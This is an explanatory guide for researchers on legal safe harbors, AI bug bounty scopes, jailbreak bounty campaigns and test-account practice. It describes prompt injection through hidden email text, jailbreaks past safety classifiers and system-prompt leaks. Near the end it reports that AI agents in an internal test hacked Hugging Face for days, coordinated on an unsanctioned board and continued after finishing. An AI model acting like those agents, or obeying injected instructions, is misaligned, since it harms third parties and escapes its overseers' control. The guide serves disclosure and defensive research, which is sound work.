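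The court's reading is clearly better for researchers who keep to the rules. It is less favorable to someone who oversteps in good faith, for example by opening a second stranger's record to confirm a flaw. The company can forgive that person and promise not to sue, as the Justice Department suggested in its 2017 framework. But it can't make the access authorized, so the researcher must rely on prosecutors to apply the 2022 policy. The case is also a warning to staff who run bounty programs, because paying a bounty for stolen data does not turn the theft into research.

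In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether a bounty program can authorize researchers in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber's hackers had such authorization. An explicit invitation from a computer's owner probably counts for something, and the Justice Department says it won't charge unauthorized access if someone with the power to allow it did so. Still, a researcher is better off with a policy that uses the word "authorized".

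### The 2024 proposal for an AI safe harbor

Companies' first safe harbors covered security research. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed extending them to research on any flaw in an AI system, including harmful outputs that the usage policy prohibits. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others ruled out much of this work. The group drew on their own experience and conversations with colleagues to describe researchers who delayed studies, picked less sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts because they feared the consequences. The group admitted that this sample was imperfect because it left out anyone who had been deterred completely.

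Researchers have asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits against researchers who follow the disclosure policy. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, which ends the research even if nobody sues.

To deter abusers from posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues proposed that protection depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get none. This works well for lawsuits, which a company can bring months later, but less well for accounts, because an impostor can keep extracting dangerous material while the company decides. For accounts, they therefore suggested two kinds of independent review. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, companies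 could run a transparent appeals process for people they suspend.

In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a follow-up brief by several of the same researchers, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

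### Safe harbor texts compared

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, has offered a standard text called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary security research since 2022. On January 20, 2026, it announced a second one for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies can adopt either or both. The table compares HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026, and with the clauses that Longpre and colleagues drafted.

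| | Anthropic's bounty policy | HackerOne's AI text | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Flaws in infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope. | Any potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome in the company's AI systems | Any behavior of the AI system, including outputs the usage policy prohibits |
| Called "authorized"? | No | Yes | Yes, under the CFAA and similar state laws |
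| Legal action by the company | None, if Anthropic finds good faith | None for good-faith research, including bypassing technical protections | None for good-faith research that follows the policy |
| Who judges good faith | Anthropic, in its "sole determination" | The text names nobody. HackerOne's guidance is that one side should not decide alone. | Not the company alone |
| Terms of service | No waiver | Limited waiver | Limited waiver |
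| Legal action by someone else | No promise to help | The company makes the good-faith research known, if the researcher asks | The company makes the good-faith research known |
| Account suspension | No promise | No explicit promise | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, an appeals process and reinstatement |

Anthropic's promise of legal protection covers good-faith research, but the words "sole determination" let the company decide what counts as good faith. A researcher could follow every rule, disagree with Anthropic about when to publish, and then learn that Anthropic no longer considers the work to be in good faith. Anthropic does say that it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the policy. A company has a fair reason to keep some discretion, since it can't promise immunity to a thief who files a report as cover. But it could exclude thieves by defining good faith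 and letting a court apply the definition.

The safe harbor also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws and to report without threats or demands for payment. It is subject to Anthropic's legal obligations, which presumably means the company could still answer a subpoena. If Anthropic changes the policy, flaws already disclosed stay under the old version. Someone who tests before a change but reports after it doesn't have that assurance, which is a good reason to report quickly.

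Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has the same safe harbor wording. In that policy, Anthropic excluded adversarial testing of its models but welcomed reports of jailbreaks, and it has kept both positions in the bounty policy. A researcher who emails a jailbreak report is therefore doing what Anthropic asks, but has no clear promise that the testing behind it was allowed. People accepted into Anthropic's separate model safety program should check what its terms promise.

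**OpenAI.** Since its 2024 extension, OpenAI's safe harbor has covered a broader range of research than Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues still found its reach ambiguous. The word "academic" is a particular problem, because a hobbyist might run the same test as a university laboratory. Longpre and colleagues named Meta and Anthropic, but not OpenAI, as companies that kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Before testing model behavior, a researcher should check OpenAI's current text for the points in the table, especially the waiver of terms.

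HackerOne's Gold Standard uses the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, so researchers can satisfy both by following the same practices. HackerOne's AI text loosens that definition by adding "unintended outcome" to the things a researcher may look for, which covers the medical advice example, and by dropping the word "solely", which may help people who also want to publish a paper. The protection applies only to work the researcher reports while the program is active. It may not cover withholding findings until the company pays, exfiltrating sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor.

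In its guidance on both texts, HackerOne argues that an organization should not decide alone whether conduct was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. HackerOne also rejects removing a safe harbor retroactively, which fits the reasoning in *Sullivan*. Its approach is fairer than letting the organization decide alone, but it doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement, so a serious dispute could still end up in court.

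HackerOne says companies also benefit from stating clearly that research is authorized. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so such a statement may help show that a researcher's brief access to customer data was not a reportable breach.

#### Which AI companies have adopted the AI text

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the standard. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch on the AI text. The fields for both standards are empty in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy on HackerOne, which is weak evidence that Anthropic had adopted neither. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so a HackerOne setting would not show its position. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied to CyberScoop's request for comment.

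A researcher can check which text a HackerOne program has adopted by looking at its program page, which shows a badge and a tab with the full text. The Gold Standard is on by default for new programs, but the AI text is optional, so a Gold Standard badge doesn't show whether the program protects jailbreaks or other research on model behavior.

### Where a safe harbor stops

A safe harbor binds only the company that gives it, as HackerOne's safe harbor text for AI research states. For example, a researcher might hide instructions in a code repository to see whether a coding assistant obeys them, and the assistant might start sending requests to the servers of the company that hosts the repository. The assistant's maker can tell the host that the research was in good faith, but it cannot stop the host from suing.

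**Criminal law.** A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. That risk is remote for most AI testing, but Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately generating certain kinds of content can itself be illegal, particularly with image and video models. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce sexual images of children could commit a crime if it does, whatever the company has promised.

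As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research by early 2024, Midjourney most often. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues withheld most other details to protect the researchers' anonymity, and all of this happened before the current AI safety programs, so the cases don't show how common suspensions are now. The cause remains, though, since abuse filters look for the same prompts that a safety tester has to send.

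**Terms of service.** A bounty program may invite a test that the company's usage policy forbids. Unless the program waives the policy for such tests, the researcher should ask the company which document prevails. A researcher who breaches the terms usually risks losing an account rather than being sued, but the company could also cite the breach to argue that the researcher did not act in good faith.

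### The copyright exemption that AI researchers did not get

A second US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, can apply even to researchers who never access anyone's data. It prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, decides which activities to exempt, and security research has an exemption. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Register's 2021 advice on that exemption.

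In 2023 a petitioner asked for a new exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI systems, and supporters wanted it to cover other AI safety research. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Register's recommendation. The Register took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues agree on that point, since the technical safe harbor was meant to solve this problem.

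The security exemption was renewed in the same round, and the current exemptions run until October 2027. Until then, AI research that isn't security research has no exemption of its own. A company can make up for most of this by promising not to sue over bypassed protections, a promise included in HackerOne's AI text.

### State AI laws in the United States

State AI legislation has done little for researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills give large developers duties such as publishing safety frameworks, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None creates an offense for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model.

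Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbor language, sees an indirect risk for people who use AI models as testing tools. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. If a researcher asks a coding assistant to help analyze a login flaw in an authorized test, the assistant can't easily verify the authorization, and most of the bills give its developer no reason to check.

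California's law and the bills modeled on it apply to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no bounty test comes near that scale. Disclose.io accepts this reading but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory cause such harm. It presents this as an inference. AI companies were already refusing requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted the bills, though the laws may reinforce that practice.

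Connecticut's law has the most useful wording because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond what was authorized, that impairs data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack under the law, but a developer may still refuse to help with the test.

### Portugal's exemption

Portugal has changed its criminal law to exempt good-faith security research from punishment even in some cases where the system's owner never gave explicit permission. A company's safe harbor can't offer that protection for systems belonging to others. The change, Decree-Law 125/2025, was published on December 4, 2025, and took effect on April 3, 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*.

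Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, sets out the main conditions. Researchers must:

- act only to find vulnerabilities, by proportionate means;
- report what they find immediately to the system's owner, the holder of the data and the national cybersecurity authority;
- avoid disrupting systems, altering data or copying more of it than necessary;
- not use phishing, other social engineering, stolen credentials, malware or denial-of-service attacks;
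- delete any data they obtained within 10 days after the flaw is fixed.

Researchers in Portugal must also not violate legally protected personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. For a chatbot, that condition may determine whether the researcher is protected, because stored conversations contain a lot of personal data. In Portugal, as elsewhere, the safest way to prove a flaw is with two test accounts and invented records.

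Woolslayer, policy counsel at HackerOne, describes the condition on money as a ban on improper financial gain, while Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a ban on acting for economic advantage. A bounty would probably be allowed under the first description but might not be under the second. Anyone who tests for bounties should get advice on the Portuguese text before relying on the exemption.

A researcher can meet the Portuguese conditions without meeting a company's, and the two sets can conflict. Portugal lets researchers keep data until 10 days after the fix, while Anthropic forbids them to keep any and OpenAI tells them to delete all copies, so they can follow the stricter rule. The reporting rules are harder to reconcile, because Portuguese law requires an immediate report to the national authority, while Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until it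 confirms in writing that they may. A researcher who wants both the legal protection and Anthropic's should ask Anthropic before testing whether it accepts reports to the authority.

The exemption also stops at the border. A researcher in Lisbon who tests servers in Virginia may still have to answer to US law.

In late 2025 the United Kingdom's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government might add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Researchers who found a flaw and reported it responsibly could then avoid conviction even if their access was unauthorized, although they might first have to raise the defence in court.

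## Working out what may be tested

A safe harbor protects only research that follows the program's rules, so a researcher needs to know the scope before sending the first request. That means finding out, in order, which systems the company has opened to testing, which kinds of flaw it wants to hear about, and which methods it allows. Systems come first because a mistake there can have the worst consequences. A researcher who tests an unlisted server may have had no permission at all, while one who reports an unwanted kind of flaw usually just isn't paid.

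Companies use "out of scope" both for findings they won't reward and for testing they don't allow. Anthropic describes its list of unwanted findings as "excluded from rewards", but makes following its limits on testing a condition for presuming that a researcher acted in good faith. In the July 2024 text of its security program, OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope but also promised safe harbor for research on them that followed the policy. For each exclusion, a researcher should check whether the company is refusing to pay for the finding or forbidding the test.

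### Which systems

Most programs name the products they cover. In late 2024, Microsoft's AI bounty covered Copilot and the AI search in Bing, while a separate Microsoft 365 bounty covered flaws in related online services. Microsoft told researchers not to worry about choosing between the two, because its staff would pass each report to the right one. Passing reports on only helps when some program covers the system. Reports of flaws in Copilot's documentation, code samples and community forums earned nothing under the AI bounty.

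A product name alone doesn't fully define what may be tested, since one chat window may depend on a dozen servers. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies writing such rules, recommends listing every component: the chat interface, the API, the software that passes requests between them, the file upload processor and any service the AI can reach. It also suggests stating plainly what the assistant should never do, such as change a user's account, so that testers have a specific claim to disprove. If a company hasn't published a list, a researcher can note which servers the product contacts in ordinary use, compare them with the policy and ask about any that are missing.

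#### New and unfinished features

Researchers may test new features at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the rewards differ. Anthropic treats flaws in a research preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month after release and pays less for them. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's short-term campaigns will have their own bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. Both approaches make sense, because a company is probably still fixing obvious faults in a preview and doesn't want to pay full price for each, but a new feature is also where outsiders are most likely to find something serious.

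Anthropic also lists problems it already knows about, and reading the list first could save a researcher time. In May 2026 it was reworking the prompts that Claude Code, its coding assistant, shows before running a command. It welcomed reports of ways to bypass these prompts, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. Anthropic considers the user responsible if they turn on the mode that accepts all edits automatically and other software then runs an edited file.

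Some rules conflict, such as two clauses on zero-days (flaws that become known before a patch exists) in Anthropic's policy. One offers case-by-case awards for public zero-days with an official patch less than 7 days old, while the other excludes widely publicized ones whose patch is less than 30 days old. A report made on the fifth day after the patch could fall under both, so the researcher should ask which applies.

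#### Tools that belong to someone else

OpenAI's Safety program accepts reports of flaws in Connectors and in links that use MCP, the standard for connecting AI products to outside tools. According to the technology news site DIGIT, OpenAI wants flaws that let someone trick or bypass the link and cause real harm, for instance by reaching data without permission or acting under another person's account. But OpenAI requires any testing of MCP risks to comply with the terms of service of every third party involved.

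The researcher has to read the terms of each connected tool before the test. If a tool's terms forbid security testing, the researcher can often use a substitute. Because the standard for connecting tools is open, a researcher can write a small server, fill it with invented records and connect the assistant to it. This tests how the assistant handles a malicious tool without touching anyone else's servers. It can't show whether a particular company's tool is faulty, which is a question for that company's own program.

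Microsoft's 2024 rules excluded flaws in software that other companies supplied through its Azure cloud, and in common web server software such as Apache. SecurityWeek has since reported that Microsoft expanded its bounty to third-party code, so the exclusion may be out of date.

The third party can also be the maker of the model. Many apps run on a model rented from another company, and users may have no way of knowing which company. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward reports to the model's maker or name the AI services they depend on. Until they do, the researcher should report to the company whose app they tested, since that company gave permission for the testing.

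### Which kinds of flaw

Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks partly because they affect only one user's session and engineers can't fix them one at a time. Reports of false answers are also hard to prove. If one account receives another account's file, the company can compare the file with its own records, find the faulty check, repair it and confirm that the same request now fails. The company has nothing similar to examine when a model gives a wrong answer about history. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon's explanation that such issues have "no clear application security impact".

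Chatbots can also invent convincing evidence of a security flaw. A model asked for a secret password may make one up, and a model asked to act as a computer may list files that don't exist. OpenAI and Microsoft both exclude this kind of made-up output. OpenAI also excludes code that runs inside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where ChatGPT is meant to run Python. Anyone who thinks they have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a standard command that identifies the machine. OpenAI published the output the command gives inside the sandbox so that researchers could compare the two before reporting.

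These exclusions do not apply when a problem affects someone's security. Under OpenAI's 2024 text, a problem with what the model says could earn a reward if it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a system in scope. A jailbreak that only produces insults would not qualify unless it also had such an impact, such as letting a user read a stranger's files, which the company could verify without judging the insults.

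Companies disagree about whether leaking a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is a security vulnerability. HackerOne treats it as one in its guide. The guide's sample reward table rates revealing a hidden system prompt as a high-severity flaw worth $5,000, and lists $500 for leaking non-sensitive instructions. Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, that it doesn't intend to prevent it, and that it publishes the prompts itself. Microsoft excludes cases where the model only appears to leak its prompt. Anthropic's position is easier to defend for its own prompts than for a business's prompts that contain access keys or customer details, which a leak would expose.

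Both companies also exclude many conventional findings that do little harm on their own:

- **Anthropic** excludes missing security best practices without a working demonstration, clickjacking (tricking someone into clicking a hidden button) on pages where a click does nothing sensitive, and physical break-ins.
- **Microsoft's 2024 rules** excluded flaws that require unlikely behavior from the user, and web redirects unless they make another flaw worse. They paid nothing for flaws of moderate or low severity, however good the report.

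### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Before March 2026, no bug bounty program paid for some dangerous flaws in OpenAI products. For example, an attacker may be able to steer an agent into deleting its user's files even when the agent's code works as designed. The Safety Bug Bounty covers such cases, which it divides into three groups.

The first concerns agents. It includes reliable prompt injections against a victim's agent and forbidden actions that an OpenAI agent performs at scale on OpenAI's website. Other harmful actions can qualify if the researcher shows that the harm is plausible and material.

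A second group covers OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals proprietary details of how the model reasons. This protects the company more than its users. The third covers account and platform integrity: getting past controls on automated use, manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evading a suspension or ban. If a flaw gives someone access to features or data beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security program instead.

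Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or gives information easily found with a search engine. The examples don't show how OpenAI would treat a jailbreak that produces something harmful and hard to find. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The need for a discrete fix was also the reason jailbreaks were kept out of the security program. A researcher with an unusual finding therefore has a better chance if the report includes a specific fix, such as asking the user to confirm before the agent sends a file to a new address.

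SecurityWeek reported a maximum reward of $7,500, for a high-severity issue that is consistently reproducible and comes with clear recommended steps or mitigations. Exceptional critical findings in the security program can earn a base bounty of up to $100,000, according to Pogorelec. A researcher whose injection exposes a broken permission check should therefore say so prominently, since staff may then move the report to the security program.

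### Jailbreak campaigns by invitation

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their public bounty programs still pay for some jailbreaks, mostly in private campaigns with a narrow target. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers had to find a single prompt that, from a clean chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The first complete success would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could grant smaller awards for partial ones.

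The scope was limited to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, so a prompt that worked only in ChatGPT would not have counted. OpenAI invited a vetted list of biological safety testers and took applications from others between April 23 and June 22, 2026.

On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into an ongoing private program for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 stayed open until July 27, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). Applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to describe their affiliation and experience.

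Anthropic runs a similar program through HackerOne and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It wants methods that draw out detailed information about biological threats despite its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block harmful requests and answers. Participants receive a set of questions and free access to a version of the model, which they may use only for authorized testing. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy, so a jailbreak that yields vague or wrong instructions earns less. It takes reports of conventional flaws, such as faulty permissions, through its other reporting channel.

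Limiting a program to five questions, or to one fixed set, solves part of the problem that keeps jailbreaks out of ordinary bounties. The company can check each answer against a rubric and pay once for a method that works on every question, rather than for thousands of individual prompts. But the limit also narrows coverage, so neither biological program would pay for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm, even though it could be just as serious.

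Anthropic has opened another route for cybersecurity jailbreaks. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it started a HackerOne program for reports of such jailbreaks and published a draft scale for rating them, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different targets or tasks the method works on;
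- how little effort it takes to turn the method into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find the method.

If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Before reporting a finding, a researcher can check whether free tools already do what the jailbroken model did. If they do, the finding has little value. Anthropic can raise a calculated rating but not lower it, which limits its ability to play down an embarrassing report, although it still assigns the four scores itself.

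Researchers can also test AI models in contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. Permission covers only the contest's own targets, so participants should check a company's rules before trying a winning prompt on its live product.

### What 264 vendors accept

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have unusually detailed policies. To see what the rest of the industry does, Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They searched for each company's reporting rules in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own site.

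The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws, though about half of the companies that make models did.

The researchers then recorded each time a policy named a kind of AI flaw and whether the policy put that flaw in scope. To check their method, two of them independently sorted 100 passages, and their results agreed closely.

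| Kind of flaw | In scope, out of all mentions |
|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 of 9 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 of 8 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful training data) | 6 of 7 |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 of 7 |

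These figures come from the 48 companies that wrote about AI flaws and are weak evidence about the other 216. Companies accept reports of model extraction almost as often as reports of customer data leaks, probably because extraction threatens their own property.

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three profiles, which tell a researcher what to expect.

The 46 companies classed as **proactive** explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and describe what they want. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight refer AI problems to a separate form or address that offers no reward. OpenAI was in this last group because the data ended in August 2025, before its Safety program opened.

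The 115 **silent** companies have a way to report flaws but no policy on AI. They may still act on reports of AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor had no AI rules in its policy but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. At 49 of these companies, the bounty platform's form includes a field for AI flaws, though the company hasn't said whether it wants such reports. A researcher should describe the security result and ask before testing anything unusual.

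The 103 **restrictive** companies either have no reporting channel (96) or reject AI reports (7). The travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product in December 2018, the earliest mention of AI the researchers found in any policy. Without a policy, a security researcher has no defined scope or safe harbor, and so should report a flaw they come across without looking for more.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of them, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favors visible failures over quiet break-ins, so the true gap may be smaller. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track safety problems through a dedicated reporting channel, but they don't conclude that bounties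 should cover all of these problems.

### Which methods

Some methods are off limits even on a listed system and for a flaw the company wants reported. Piao and colleagues found rules for testers in 73% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 39% of the others. Some of these rules are too broad to be useful. One company prohibited any action that could harm its AI systems, which, read literally, might rule out most security tests.

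#### Denial of service and heavy traffic

A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a system so that other people can't use it. Anthropic and Microsoft both forbid these attacks, along with automated tools that generate a lot of traffic, but neither gives a numerical limit. This is a problem for AI researchers because they have to repeat a prompt injection to measure how often it works. Twenty attempts at the speed of a person typing should be fine, but a researcher should get written permission before running thousands. HackerOne's guide recommends that companies publish their rate limits and explain how testers can ask for changes, which would remove most of the uncertainty.

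The OpenAI Safety program rewards researchers for finding ways around limits on automated use, but the security rules forbid disrupting systems. A researcher can follow both by exceeding the limit only slightly. If an account may send 100 messages an hour, ten more successful messages are enough to show that the limit has failed, and sending another 10,000 would only add load. Forbidden actions "at scale" are harder to demonstrate with so small a test, but a researcher could repeat the action a few times, explain why nothing would have stopped the next thousand, and let OpenAI's engineers confirm it.

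#### Deceiving people

Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information, for example with a fake login email. Microsoft forbids it against anyone, and Anthropic forbids it against its employees, contractors and representatives. Prompt injection looks similar but targets a model, and programs that accept injection reports expect researchers to try it on their own accounts.

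Testing a chatbot can involve deceiving a person if the chatbot passes conversations to human staff. For example, a researcher might send a support chatbot hidden instructions asking for a password reset, and the chatbot might forward the request to an employee. The researcher should find out beforehand whether the chatbot hands conversations over, and end the test if it does so unexpectedly.

Microsoft reserves the right to respond to any activity on its networks that appears malicious, so its automatic defenses may block a researcher who is following every rule. If that happens, the researcher should contact the program rather than look for a way around the block, unless they have permission to test the block itself.

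### When an AI agent does the testing

Researchers increasingly have AI agents that can search for flaws on their own, which raises the question of who is responsible when an agent goes outside the program's scope. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers to their test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

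OpenAI had built and was running the agents, so it was clearly responsible for them. Responsibility is less obvious when an independent researcher rents a model from one company to test another company's product. Anthropic's bounty policy has a rule about AI-written reports but none about agents that run tests. Its conditions all apply to "you", the person taking part, and an agent can't accept terms or receive a safe harbor. The natural reading is that whoever starts the agent is responsible for every request it sends. The model's maker may share the blame if the agent ignored clear instructions, but a researcher shouldn't count on that as a defense.

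The owner of a server suffers the same intrusion whether the researcher chose to attack it or the agent wandered onto it. The researcher's intent may matter more to a prosecutor, since US anti-hacking law concerns intentional access. But lack of intent is a less convincing reason for leniency if the researcher had seen the agent stray before and let it continue.

The safer course is to enforce the scope outside the agent, where its own decisions can't change it:

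- Let its network connection reach only the servers on the program's list.
- Give it passwords for test accounts and nothing else.
- Cap the number of requests it can send per minute.
- Require a person's approval before it tries a new target.
- Keep a log of every request, so that any mistake can be reported accurately.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. Someone still has to watch the agent and be ready to stop it.

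The model's maker may block this work altogether. Anthropic classed bug bounties and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) as "high-risk dual use" and expected Fable 5 to block them until the company could better restrict access to known good actors. It expected to allow many searches for flaws that other tools can already find, but said it would still block a large share of these requests. Permission from the company being tested doesn't change these limits. A researcher who jailbreaks the model to get past them is also testing the model maker's safeguards, and needs the maker's permission too.

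Some companies use a contract to set what may be tested. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defenses. OpenAI supplies the models and owns the systems under test, so the two sides can agree in advance on what the models may attack. An outside bounty hunter has to work out what is allowed from two or more sets of published rules.

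### Sorting six findings

A hypothetical assistant called Marlow reads email, runs Python code in a sandbox and connects to another company's note-taking app. Marlow's maker has the same reporting channels as OpenAI. A researcher working with two test accounts makes six discoveries.

| Finding | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an identifier in a request from one test account brings up a chat saved in the other. | Security program | The server failed to check who was asking. |
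| Hidden text in an email makes the victim account's assistant send a file to the attacker in seven attempts out of ten. | Safety program | An attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent. |
| A role-play prompt gets Marlow to insult the user. | Model-behavior form | This is a jailbreak that affects nobody else. |
| Marlow runs the user's Python code, and the machine's details match those of the sandbox. | Nowhere | Marlow's maker designed it to do this. |
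| The note app shows the researcher's private note to anyone with the link, even without a login. | Third party | The fault is on the note company's server. |
| After the company suspends one of the test accounts, a flaw lets the researcher use it again. | Safety program | Evading a suspension is an account integrity problem. |

Slightly different facts would change where several of these findings belong. If the hidden email had worked because Marlow's server never checked whether the assistant was allowed to open that file, the finding would belong in the security program. The last finding would belong there too if the flaw had unlocked a paid feature instead of a suspended account, since the user would then have gone beyond their permissions.

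The note app requires the most care. The researcher can open their own note while logged out, if the app's terms allow it, but mustn't try links to other people's notes to see how far the problem extends. They should then stop testing and report the problem to the note company. If Marlow created the public link without asking, the researcher should also report that to Marlow's maker, because that part of the fault is in Marlow.

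The answer would also change if the role-play prompt produced detailed instructions for making a pathogen. The researcher should then stop testing and look for a private bug bounty program for biological risks to apply to, because a public report containing the prompt would help the people the safeguard was meant to stop.

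## Testing only from one's own accounts

A researcher who owns two accounts can show, without involving a stranger, that one user can reach another's data. The researcher uses one account as the attacker and the other as the victim, whose account holds something the attacker shouldn't be able to get. If the attacker's account gets it, the separation between users has failed.

Testing from one's own accounts comes from ordinary web testing. According to OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, part of a guide for web testers, the best test uses at least two users who own different things, such as purchase records or private messages. A tester who owns both accounts knows the names of the files in each and doesn't have to guess them. OWASP presents this as a way to save time, but on a live service it also protects people, because a correct guess could open a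 stranger's file.

OWASP also suggests testing with users who have different privileges, such as an ordinary user and an administrator. For an AI product, a tester might add a third account that administers a business workspace, then check whether an ordinary member can change settings that only the administrator should control.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic ask for

Microsoft encourages researchers to create "test accounts or trial tenants" to check whether one account or tenant can access another. A trial tenant is a temporary version of the space a business customer gets.

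Microsoft also specifies the type of account. The consumer version of Copilot is in scope only when tested from a personal account. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot that required participants to use a work or school account. In both programs, Microsoft asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible, to show that it is used for security research.

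Anthropic requires researchers to identify themselves. They must open every account with their @wearehackerone.com email address and add a header called X-HackerOne-Handle, containing their HackerOne username, to their requests. A header is a line of information that a browser or script sends with a request. Adding one usually takes a browser extension, a script or a proxy (a program that sits between the browser and the server and can edit the traffic). Anthropic requires the same kind of email address for its private model safety program.

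The address is an alias that forwards mail to the researcher's real inbox. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Email Alias*, a researcher can make as many versions as they need by adding a plus sign and any text after the username. Someone with the username "rivera" could open the attacker's account as rivera+a@wearehackerone.com and the victim's as rivera+b@wearehackerone.com.

The alias only receives mail, and it doesn't accept messages from an address tied to the researcher's own HackerOne account. So researchers can use it to sign up, but not as the mailbox when testing an email assistant.

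### What identification does for each side

Anthropic says it set both requirements to help it investigate and confirm reports. If a report describes a request made at 14:05 from a named account, an engineer can find that request in the server's records and see what the server did. Without a label, the engineer might have to pick the request out from every other user's traffic.

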